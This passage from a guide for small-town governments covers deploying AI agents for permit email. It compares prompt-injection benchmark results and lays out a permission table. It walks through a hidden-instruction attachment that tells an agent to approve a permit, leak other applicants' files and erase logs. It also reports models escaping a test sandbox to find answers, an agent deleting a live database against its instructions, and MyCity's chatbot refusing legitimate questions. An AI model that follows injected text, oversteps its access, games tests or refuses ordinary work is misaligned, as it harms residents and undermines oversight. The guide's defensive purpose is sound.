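The table lists that competition alongside other tests. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Anthropic reported the results for Fable 5.1. The last row comes from *INFUSE*, in which Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that type commands directly into a computer.

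| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Gray Swan's set of strong attacks | 4.7% on one try, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one try, 78.6% within 200 |
| 13 models, March 2026 | Public competition | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Attacks through tools and outside content | 3.77% on average |
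| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Coding tasks, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% of attempts, or 12.80% with added safeguards |
| 19 models, October 2026 | INFUSE, 40 long computer tasks | 3.2% to 41.9%, with a mean of 19.6% |

A permit office should pay most attention to the results for repeated attempts, because a stranger can email it every day. When a vendor quotes a failure rate, the office should also ask how the attacks reached the model, since a permit agent rarely faces attacks typed directly into the chat. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of those attacks, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded about 75 times as often.

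Among the best results, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.0% of the time, even when attackers had 15 tries, in the tool-use part of Gray Swan's benchmark, which is the part closest to permit work. With its full safeguards on, the model also resisted every attack in 110 web-browsing scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a similar result for an earlier Anthropic model, but notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

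These scores can worsen quickly when the attacks improve. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 tries. In Anthropic's September report, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, the figure was 4.8%. For Fable 5.1, the success rate on coding tasks rose from 9.26% to 56.87% when Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic treats that result as a stress test because the attacker was trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and had 200 tries at each. A permit office is unlikely to face such an attacker, but the result shows that a low success rate for known attacks doesn't guarantee safety against new ones.

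The same test showed that naming a model in the contract doesn't ensure that it will answer every request. Anthropic's filters for hacking-related requests sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through the older model. The town should ask which other models may answer in place of the one it is paying for.

Vendors are hard to compare because they report different things from different tests, as VentureBeat found when it reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish on the subject. On Gray Swan's common benchmark, attacks on the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time. For most other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. These differences are large enough to affect which product a town buys.

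The town should tell its agent to treat attachments as information only, but that isn't enough on its own. On cases where attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues found that stricter written instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did their ordinary work less well. Separate filtering programs only cut it to about 44%.

A clerk also shouldn't expect the agent to warn them about a hostile instruction. The agents in INFUSE explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs, so even an agent that ignores such an instruction may carry on without mentioning it. The town needs limits that still work when the model fails and nobody notices.

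### Controls for a small office

Giving the agent its own login is the most valuable control, because a town can't restrict an account the agent shares with a clerk or another program without restricting them too. The Australian Government's technical standard requires federal agencies to give each agent a unique identity and only the access it needs. Creating the account may take a small town an hour.

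The agent's new login should start with permission to read a few folders and change nothing. The town can then add permissions one at a time and write down the reason for each. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive access, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Read-only access prevents wrong changes but not leaks, so the list of folders should be short.

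The town should next list the tools the agent may use and block all others. A list of forbidden tools is weaker because it doesn't cover tools the vendor adds later. An approved list is hard to enforce on an agent that operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, since it can click on anything visible to its account. So a town should prefer a product that connects to the permit system through a few defined actions, such as "open this application".

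The digital key an agent uses to sign in should expire quickly. A thief may be able to use a stolen key for a year if it lasts that long, but if it expires after an hour, he has to steal another or find a way to renew it. The vendor usually decides how these keys work. If a product offers only permanent keys, IT staff can replace them every three months and whenever an employee who had access to them leaves.

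The agent should also have no access to backups or administrator accounts, which attackers on city networks look for. A login with narrow permissions should already block this access, but an account can inherit extra rights from a group that someone added it to years ago. The IT staff can check by signing in as the agent and trying to open the backup system. If it opens, the login has too much access, even if the settings page shows otherwise.

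Logs are of little use if the agent can edit them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an update agent with broad access to an organisation's files. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. The example town can use separate software to record the agent's actions and copy the records to storage that the agent's login can't open.

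Limits on spending and on the number of actions come last because they reduce the damage from an attack but don't prevent it. From 5 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, an agent that makes one change a minute could make 3,780. With a limit of 30 a day, it could make at most 120 over those four calendar days. The town answers about ten permit emails on a working day, so that limit would rarely interfere with the clerks' work. Some vendors charge by use, and Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the government of New South Wales, advises agencies to set up cost alerts before a pilot begins.

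### The example town's permission table

Digital NSW also advises agencies to define what an agent may read, write and delete, what needs human approval and what only people may do. The agent must not be able to change these limits. The example town's limits fit on one sheet of paper.

| System | May read | May write | Needs human approval | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit inbox | New messages and attachments | Draft replies | Sending a reply | Forwarding or deleting mail; opening other mailboxes |
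| Permit database | The one application that matches the message | Nothing | Changing the status to "waiting for applicant" | Approving, refusing or deleting applications; changing fees; searching other files |
| Service-request queue | New requests, after a filter has removed possible emergencies | The category and the team | Closing or merging requests | Deleting requests |
| Town website | Published rules and forms | Nothing | — | Editing pages; opening other websites |
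| Finance, police and personnel systems | Nothing | Nothing | — | All access |
| Backups and administrator accounts | Nothing | Nothing | — | All access |
| The agent's logs and permissions | Nothing | Nothing | — | All access; other software records its actions |

The table's biggest change is to the agent's access to the permit database. Until now, the town's agent could update an application's status by itself. The table instead has it suggest the change, which the clerk accepts with one click when she sends the reply, so the agent's login no longer needs permission to change permit files. If the click takes five seconds, this adds about 17 minutes to her work for 200 replies over four weeks.

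Limiting the agent to one resident's application takes more work. Ordinary software compares the sender's email address with the addresses on file and gives the agent only the matching application. The reply goes to the address on file. If a stranger fakes a resident's address, the real resident gets the reply, and the agent can read no one else's private data. Someone with no application gets a general reply based on the published rules.

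The agent can sort service requests without approval because a clerk can fix a wrong category in seconds. But if the agent uses the same login for sorting and drafting, a pothole report written to manipulate it reaches a program that can also open permit files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions. If the product allows it, the town should use separate logins for sorting and drafting.

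### One malicious attachment

Suppose a fence permit applicant uploads a plan containing instructions for the agent in text too faint for a clerk to notice. The instructions are to approve the application, send other applicants' files to an outside address and erase the evidence. Suppose also that the agent follows them.

Without the table, the agent uses a shared account that can read every mailbox, change any permit file and send email. It marks the fence as approved, and the applicant may start building that afternoon. It then searches the database, emails the files it finds to the outside address, and deletes both the sent message and the log entries. The approval looks like any other change made by that account. The town may learn of the attack only when a neighbour complains about the fence or a resident finds her details online. Even then, the town can't tell which files the attacker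 received, so it may have to notify everyone whose file the account could open.

With the limits in the table, the model reads the same text and makes the same mistake, but the permit system rejects the approval because the agent's login can't change the file. The agent also can't send email or collect other applications, since it has access to only this one. The separate log records each refused attempt. If the IT staff have set up an alert for refusals, the permit supervisor sees the alert when she next checks her email, opens the plan and finds the text. The incident takes her and the IT staff perhaps an hour.

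The draft reply remains a risk even with the limits in the table. The agent might write that the fence is approved, and a hurried clerk might send the draft, leaving the applicant with a written promise from the town.

Permission settings are also software, which can have flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a July test in which OpenAI asked several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to complete a hacking benchmark. The models found an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was running, escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to look for the answers. A permit agent is much less likely to do the same, because OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and the models' task was to hack. The agency recommended several overlapping layers of protection in response. For the example town, that means keeping the backups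 disconnected as well as blocking the agent's login from accessing them.

### What the town can set and what only the vendor can

Most of the table depends on settings the town already controls. In a typical office suite, an administrator can create a separate account for the agent, choose which mailboxes and folders it can open, stop automatic forwarding to outside addresses and require approval before anyone connects a new app. The IT staff can keep the account out of administrator groups and cancel its keys. None of this requires knowledge of AI, though in some suites the finer controls are only available with more expensive licences.

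Older permit systems are often an obstacle because some offer only full access or none. In that case, the town can export the few fields the agent needs to a separate copy each night and let the agent read only that copy. The information may be a day old, so the agent might draft a request for a site plan that a resident sent that morning, and the clerk would have to catch the mistake. This is inconvenient, but safer than giving the agent full access to every permit.

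An assistant built into office software generally works with the employee's permissions, so it can open any file the employee can. If someone once shared a folder of personnel files with all staff, the assistant may find it within seconds, while a clerk might never have looked. Before turning on such an assistant, the IT staff should search for folders that everyone can open and restrict access to those that hold private data.

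Only the vendor or the model's developer can change how the agent handles hostile text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes several of Microsoft's defences. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can tell it from instructions, and FIDES controls the flow of information by fixed rules instead of relying on the model's judgement. Anthropic checks incoming material before its model acts on it, and in some products also blocks dangerous actions the model attempts. In the stronger coding test, the checks on incoming material alone cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%.

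The town can't add these defences to a product or inspect them, but it can ask which ones are on in the version it is buying and whether its staff will see a notice when one blocks something. The vendor also has to build the features that match each message to a single application, issue short-lived keys and limit the agent's tools.

Some vendors will ask for an administrator account because it makes installation easier. The IT staff should ask which actions require that access and offer narrower permissions for those actions. If the vendor can't name any, or says the product won't run without full access, the town should not connect the product. Clerks can still paste an applicant's question into an approved drafting tool, leaving out the applicant's name and address, and send the answer themselves.

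## Testing the agent before residents rely on it

Limiting an agent's permissions can stop it from approving a fence, but not from drafting a letter that wrongly says the fence needs no permit. A chatbot with no permissions can mislead people just as badly. The best-documented example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions from autumn 2023 until early 2026.

### MyCity

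New York announced the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages about running a business. In a small note on the chatbot's page, the city warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased" content, but it also said on the page that the chatbot would provide official information.

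Five months later, journalists asked the chatbot questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published in March 2024 with the local news site THE CITY, reported answers that contradicted the law. Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, found the errors on lockouts and rent when she tried the chatbot herself.

| Question | MyCity's answer | The law |
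|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the owner's family lives |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Is there any limit on rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
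| May a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal rule |

All six errors favoured the business owner. A test with only neutral questions, such as where to apply for a licence, could have missed all of them.

The chatbot was also inconsistent. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, and the news site Quartz got the correct answer to a similar question. But when ten Markup staff members each asked the voucher question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. A city employee who tested the question only once could have gotten a correct answer and missed the problem.

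New York left the chatbot online and added a stronger warning against using its answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported that it also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, and that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

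Mayor Eric Adams defended the decision by saying that anyone who knows technology "knows this is how it's done". Some faults do appear only when real people use a system. But a city can recruit people who know they are testing it, instead of relying on business owners who are looking up the law, as New York did.

The city later corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was now refusing legitimate questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance. In one report, city staff reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had not answered 23 of them.

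Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's answers. The auditors got no useful answer when they asked about a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old", but a detailed one when they asked about a "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer. People still learning English would probably run into this problem more often than the officials who approved the chatbot.

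The city told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the figure using the number of questions people asked, and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The city and the auditors also disagreed about user feedback. Of the 70 people who rated an answer that July and August, 50 (71%) gave a thumbs down. The city divided negative ratings by all the chatbot's responses and got about 2%. Neither feedback figure measures accuracy, because only about 3% of questions received a rating and users may like a wrong answer.

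The city gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence of testing before launch. The summary was not detailed enough to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The auditors recommended structured testing, but the city rejected the recommendation and said it already did such testing.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations alone cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

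### Why the right documents were not enough

Chatbots of this kind usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the passages on the city's web pages closest in meaning to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer can be wrong even when every page is correct, because the search may miss a relevant passage or the model may misstate the ones it receives.

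A resident of the example town might ask how close to the property line she can build "a small deck out back". The town's deck page gives the minimum distance as ten feet. Its page on garden sheds lists three feet and uses the words "small" and "back" several times. If the search returns the shed page, the model may report the shed rule accurately and link to an official source, but the rule doesn't apply to decks. If the search returns nothing about distances, the model may answer that no rule exists. MyCity's claim that no regulation required businesses to accept cash looks like the second kind of error, though no public account confirms the cause.

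Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, measured how often each stage fails. They gave ten models a search tool and 4,097 multiple-choice questions based on government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. Whenever a model got a question wrong, they asked it again and gave it the correct page. On average, the model had not searched in 34.5% of the errors, and had searched but missed the right page in 37.6%.

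In most of the other cases, the model found the right page but still answered wrongly. A few errors, between 2.3% and 4.8% depending on the model, remained even when the researchers supplied the page. In one of these, according to the page, a child at secondary school could qualify for an Australian childcare subsidy if aged "13 or under" or "14 to 18 with disability". GPT-5.4 quoted both conditions correctly, then chose an option that covered every child from 13 to 18 who needed supervision.

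The town should ask for a product that shows which passages the agent used for each answer. If the agent used an outdated fee page, a clerk can fix the problem by deleting the page, but if it misread the right page, only the vendor can help.

### Building the test

The test questions should come from residents. Staff at the example town's front desk can draw 100 at random from the past year's emails and phone notes, and remove the names. The sample should cover a full year because people ask about decks in April and snow in January. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, based the style of their 22,066 test questions on real forum posts, because questions that AI models invent tend to be stiffer and tidier than what people write.

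The permit department should write the correct answers before anyone sees the agent's. Each answer should cite the rule and list what a reply must include, such as the ten-foot distance and the need for a site plan. If two employees disagree about an answer, the town has found a problem with its rules and should fix it before an agent explains those rules to anyone.

A random sample will contain few of the kinds of questions MyCity answered wrongly, so the town should add 20 difficult ones and score them separately.

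| Type of question | Example | What a correct answer does |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids what the asker wants | "Can I start digging before my permit arrives?" | Says no and cites the rule |
| The question contains a false claim | "Since small decks are exempt, do I just start?" | Corrects the claim first |
| Another government is responsible | "When will you fix the hole on the state highway?" | Names the state agency and how to reach it |
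| A detail is missing | "How close to the line can I build?" | Asks what the resident wants to build |
| Nobody can answer yet | "Will the board approve my exception?" | Declines to guess and gives a contact |

Published research supports including the less obvious types of question. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) found that a large city's chatbot had trouble identifying which government was responsible for a location. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) used a separate set of 61 questions to check whether public-service chatbots declined requests they should decline. At least half of the town's 20 questions should still be of the first type, and the town attorney should check the answers to those.

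Staff should ask each difficult question ten times in the same words, starting a new conversation each time so that the agent can't copy its earlier answer. They should then ask the question once with careless spelling and grammar, and once in the language residents use most after English. The Markup found similar errors when it questioned MyCity in other languages.

This produces 340 replies: 100 to the ordinary questions and 240 to the difficult ones. If writing each of the 120 correct answers takes ten minutes and checking each reply takes two, the test takes about 31 hours, or most of one person's working week, which is a lot for a small office. Later rounds take about 11 hours because the correct answers already exist.

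The permit supervisor should write down the pass mark and give it to the town manager before the first run. New York's argument over 95% shows how easily people can choose a flattering calculation once they have the results. A reasonable pass mark for the example town would be:

- no reply to a difficult question that could lead someone to break the law, lose money or miss a deadline;
- no more than two wrong replies to the 100 ordinary questions;
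- no more than ten refusals of ordinary questions that the town's website answers.

The limit on refusals stops a vendor from passing the test with an agent that hardly answers anything.

If the agent fails, someone has to fix the cause and then rerun the whole test, because a change that repairs one answer can spoil another. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes six criteria for the British government's chatbot, including accuracy, completeness and consistency. Each change had to improve at least one without making the others worse. The town should also withhold about 20 of the ordinary questions from the vendor, which might otherwise correct only those answers and leave the underlying fault.

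The town should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the council changes an ordinance. If the council changes the setback from ten feet to eight, staff should first update the website and the test's correct answers, then check that the agent no longer says ten. Its search may still find the old figure in old meeting minutes and forms.

### What a pass proves

An agent that answers all 100 ordinary questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 3%. If it gets 3% of questions wrong, its chance of answering 100 independent questions correctly is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A perfect score therefore rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. When every answer is correct, dividing three by the number of questions gives roughly this limit, so 300 correct answers lower it to about 1%.

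Even if the agent makes no errors in testing, it could still have an error rate of 3%, which would mean six wrong drafts among the example town's 200 replies every four weeks. The clerk may catch most of them.

The limit rises quickly once errors appear:

| Wrong answers in the test | Highest likely error rate, 100 questions | Highest likely error rate, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
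| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% |

These figures hold only for questions like the ones in the sample, which is why the sample should be random. They also require 100 different questions. Asking the same 100 questions three times gives less certainty than asking 300 different ones, because an agent that misunderstands the setback rule will probably get it wrong every time.

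Repeating a question also helps find faults that appear only some of the time. If the agent gets a question wrong one time in five, a single try has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, while ten tries have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the fault is rarer and appears one time in 20, ten tries have only about a 40% chance of revealing it.

Requiring zero errors on the 100 ordinary questions would reject most good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would get all 100 right only 37% of the time. If the town allows up to two errors, that agent passes 92% of the time, while an agent that gets 5% wrong passes only 12% of the time. Repeated attempts raise the worse agent's chance of passing. With three attempts on new questions and no improvement in between, it would pass at least once about 31% of the time.

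### Testing what an agent does

Testers should check what an agent does as well as what it writes, because it can write a perfect letter and change the wrong file. It may also fail to follow its instructions. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in April 2026, although its instructions forbade destructive operations. The first tests should therefore use a copy of the town's data on a machine that can't send email or reach the real permit system.

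The example town can make the copy by restoring its permit database from a backup, which it should do every three months anyway. If the vendor can see the copy, staff should first replace residents' names and addresses.

The IT staff can then run 50 past applications through the agent and compare the database before and after. The comparison should cover every record, including those the agent had no reason to touch. Some cases should be deliberately awkward:

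- two open applications at the same address;
- the same email arriving twice;
- a drawing with a hidden instruction to approve the application;
- a permit system that stops responding halfway through a task.

The last case shows whether the agent reports a failure or claims to have finished. In the hidden-instruction case, the IT staff should check that the agent's login blocks the approval and that the attempt appears in the log.

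The agent then goes through a four-week trial on live messages, in which it drafts replies and suggests categories and status changes but takes no action. The clerk does her work as usual without seeing the drafts or suggestions, because she might simply agree with them, and the trial would then overstate how good they are. The permit supervisor compares the two sets of decisions and judges who was right when they differ, which will sometimes be the agent.

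If the agent is wrong on 10 of 200 messages, its measured error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 9%. Four weeks of messages may not include any reports of a gas leak, so staff should add a few invented emergencies to check that the filter sends them to a person. A trial in January also gives staff little evidence of how the agent will handle the spring rush of deck applications, which is one reason checks must continue after launch.

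### Published tests of government chatbots

The best published result comes from GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the British government's national guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%, because of the team's own work and better models. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers and often marked one inaccurate because it covered only part of a question, so the remaining 10% were not all false.

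The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got a fully accurate reply. It also blocked all 508 attempts by users to trick it into an inappropriate response. By the same arithmetic as before, up to about 0.6% of similar attempts could still succeed, and a determined expert might succeed more often.

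Before the public used GOV.UK Chat, government staff tried to break it. A dozen users then tested it, and a private pilot for 1,000 users followed, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Later pilots involved more than 10,000 people. A small town can't match those numbers, but it can follow the same order and invite a dozen residents to try a chatbot before releasing it to everyone.

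LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, reports lower accuracy on tax questions in May 2026 than the official 90%, though LITRG used far fewer questions and gave no percentage. The chatbot correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return. But it said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, which can be wrong and very expensive. An average across all topics can hide a weak one, so the example town should also check its results for fences, decks and fees separately.

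Canada's results are worse, but the test was very small. Federal auditors asked Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, six questions in 2025 and got two accurate answers, while public AI tools got five right, according to a committee transcript on openparliament.ca. Two out of six is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%. A news report in the AI Incident Database says the agency estimated accuracy at 70% for Charlie and about 90% for an unreleased version.

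People make mistakes too. The Government of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres* reports that the agency's phone staff correctly answered only 17% of the auditors' general questions on individual tax and just over 54% of those on business tax or benefits. A town should therefore give some of its test questions to a clerk who didn't help write the answers. If the clerk gets 85% right and the agent gets 95%, rejecting the agent for its mistakes would leave residents worse off, although the seriousness of the errors also matters.

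The CIVI results are the most relevant to local government and the least encouraging. The best model answered 78% of all questions correctly, compared with 93% for five people who could search the web for as long as they liked. The ten models averaged 66% on federal questions and 57% on local ones. The scoring was strict, since a model had to select every correct option and no wrong ones. The models were also tested as general assistants searching the whole web, so a chatbot that reads only one town's pages might do better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

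MyCity's faults are probably less common now, but they still occur. The tax answer about the house was as confident and as wrong as MyCity's answer about vouchers. Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models on questions about British government services and found that their accuracy varied widely and that they rarely declined to answer. Neither that study nor CIVI covers the newest models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of MyCity's questions on them. Before signing a contract, a town can run a similar test by writing six questions whose lawful answer would disappoint the person asking and putting each to the vendor's product ten times. Checking the 60 replies takes about two hours.

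## Supervising and stopping an agent with few staff

An agent that has passed its tests will still make mistakes in daily use, and a small town has to catch them with the staff it already has. The town also needs a way to stop the agent outside office hours.

### Which supervision suits which action

Human approval means a person must accept a proposed action before the agent can carry it out. It suits actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a resident a letter. It also takes the most staff time of any form of supervision, because someone must review every proposed action, including the correct ones.

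If a clerk can easily reverse an action, the town can let the agent act and have staff check a random sample afterwards. The sample measures how often the agent is wrong, but mistakes outside it go uncorrected. If the agent sends 5% of service requests to the wrong team, checking 20 a week gives a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake that week, and checking 50 gives a 92% chance.

Automatic limits and alerts work at night and take almost no staff time until something unusual happens. But they catch only problems that someone can write a rule for. For example, software can flag an agent that sends 200 replies in an hour, but it won't detect a single reply that gives the wrong setback.

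| Action in the example town | Supervision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a reply | A clerk approves each one | A resident may build or pay because of it |
| Changing a permit file's status | A clerk accepts the change with the reply | A wrong status looks like any other entry |
| Sorting service requests | A clerk checks 50 a week | Moving a misfiled request takes seconds |
| Trying to open a barred system | Automatic block and alert | It should never happen, so one attempt deserves a look |
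| Working outside office hours | Automatic block | Nobody is there to notice a problem |

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* similarly advises federal staff to build in a review before an agent sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates records, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. In the example town, only sorting qualifies for that exception.

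The town has to decide which actions need approval, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against leaving that decision to the agent. An agent told to ask for help "when unsure" would act without approval when it was confident but wrong, and a hostile attachment could contain a false statement that no review is necessary.

The agent can still help by flagging work for extra review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems with almost identical accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second only 29.6%, probably because the second was better at picking out the cases that needed a person. That reliability is far too low for permit replies, but the difference shows why a town should ask how well a product identifies its own doubtful drafts.

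An approval step also fails if the agent's output triggers other software that acts without approval. The Canadian guide describes a hypothetical agent that drafts replies to service tickets. During a surge, it starts causing tickets to close because the ticketing system automatically marks them as resolved after certain replies. Some clients get incomplete service, and staff have to reopen their cases. The example town's IT staff should therefore send a test reply and check what else changes in the permit system.

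### What review costs

Suppose the example town now has the agent draft replies to service requests as well as permit emails. It writes 60 drafts a day instead of ten, and the IT staff have raised its daily limit to match. Writing 60 replies by hand, averaging eight minutes each, would take a clerk eight hours. Reviewing the drafts at three minutes each takes three hours, so the agent saves five hours a day.

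Over 250 working days, the agent writes 15,000 drafts. If 4% are wrong, that makes 600 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of them still lets 120 reach residents, about one every two working days. That may be fewer than before, since a clerk who writes all 15,000 replies by hand and gets 1% wrong sends out 150 wrong replies a year.

When the office is busy, the clerk's review time can fall from three minutes to 30 seconds. That is long enough to read a short draft but not to open the file, so the clerk will catch only mistakes that are visible in the text, such as a promise of approval. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors a permit clerk catches at that speed. The table uses an assumed rate of 30%, and also includes a case in which a careful reviewer catches only half of the errors.

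| Review of each draft | Hours a day | Share of errors caught | Errors a year that reach residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3 | 80% | 120 |
| 3 minutes | 3 | 50% | 300 |
| 30 seconds | 0.5 | 30% | 420 |
| None | 0 | 0% | 600 |

The hurried review saves 625 staff hours a year compared with the three-minute review but lets through 300 more errors. Even if each of those errors takes an hour to fix, the office still saves 325 hours. But the errors harm residents, for example when someone digs footings in the wrong place because a letter from the town was wrong. A town manager who looks only at hours saved will therefore tend to reward careless approval.

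If the office can spare just one hour a day for review, the agent should draft 20 replies a day, not 60. The clerk can write the most urgent remaining replies by hand, and the rest will have to wait.

### How well people catch an agent's errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Recent experiments suggest that it is optimistic to assume human reviewers will catch 80% of errors.

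In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which are errors that produce no warning. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive. A permit clerk's work is much closer to the second situation, because if 4% of drafts are wrong, she sees 24 good ones for every bad one.

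Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing their results from the previous round did not correct their overconfidence. Asking the clerk whether she reads the drafts carefully will therefore reveal little, even if she answers honestly.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which appears to describe the same experiment, says that the 36 participants missed defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A permit clerk who rereads a letter to see whether it sounds right is running a generic check. A better check is to open the drawing, find the distance to the property line and compare it with the ordinance. A short list of facts to look up, printed beside each draft, would encourage this.

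A better review screen may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on three user studies. People missed small but important errors when they read a long list of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A town should be wary of a vendor who offers an attractive review screen as evidence of safety.

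Medicine offers the closest parallel to drafting replies to residents. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff made little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Newer models may write better drafts, but these findings cast doubt on the five hours saved in the example town. If the clerk had to rewrite half the drafts after reviewing them, the 60 replies would take seven hours, and the agent would save one hour instead of five.

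### Signs that review has become a formality

None of these studies followed a clerk through months of routine approvals, so a town has to measure its own catch rate. The permit supervisor can plant five wrong drafts a week among the real ones, addressed to a test mailbox so that no resident receives them. If the clerk catches 16 of 20 in four weeks, her measured rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between 56% and 94%. The supervisor should spread the planted drafts through the week, because people's attention seems to fade soon after they see an error. She should also tell the clerk about the practice and use the results to adjust the workload, not to punish anyone.

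The town's ordinary records contain other signs:

- The clerk has corrected nothing for a week. With 300 drafts, 4% of them wrong and 80% of those caught, she should have corrected about ten.
- Approvals come in bursts, such as 40 in the ten minutes before closing time.
- The clerk approves drafts without opening the permit files they concern.
- Long, complicated drafts take her no longer than short ones.
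- Residents report more errors than the clerk finds.

A week without corrections could also mean that the agent has improved, and the town can use the planted drafts to tell which explanation is right. If the clerk misses most of them, the town should halve the number of drafts the clerk reviews, or split the work between two people in sessions of no more than an hour.

The Canadian guide calls it "automation drift" when staff gradually start treating an agent's suggestions as decisions. It recommends having experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and comparing their results with the agent's. The example town can do this on the days its clerks practise working without the agent.

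### Agents that exceed their instructions

Reviewing drafts covers only the work an agent submits. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its own agents did things nobody had asked for.

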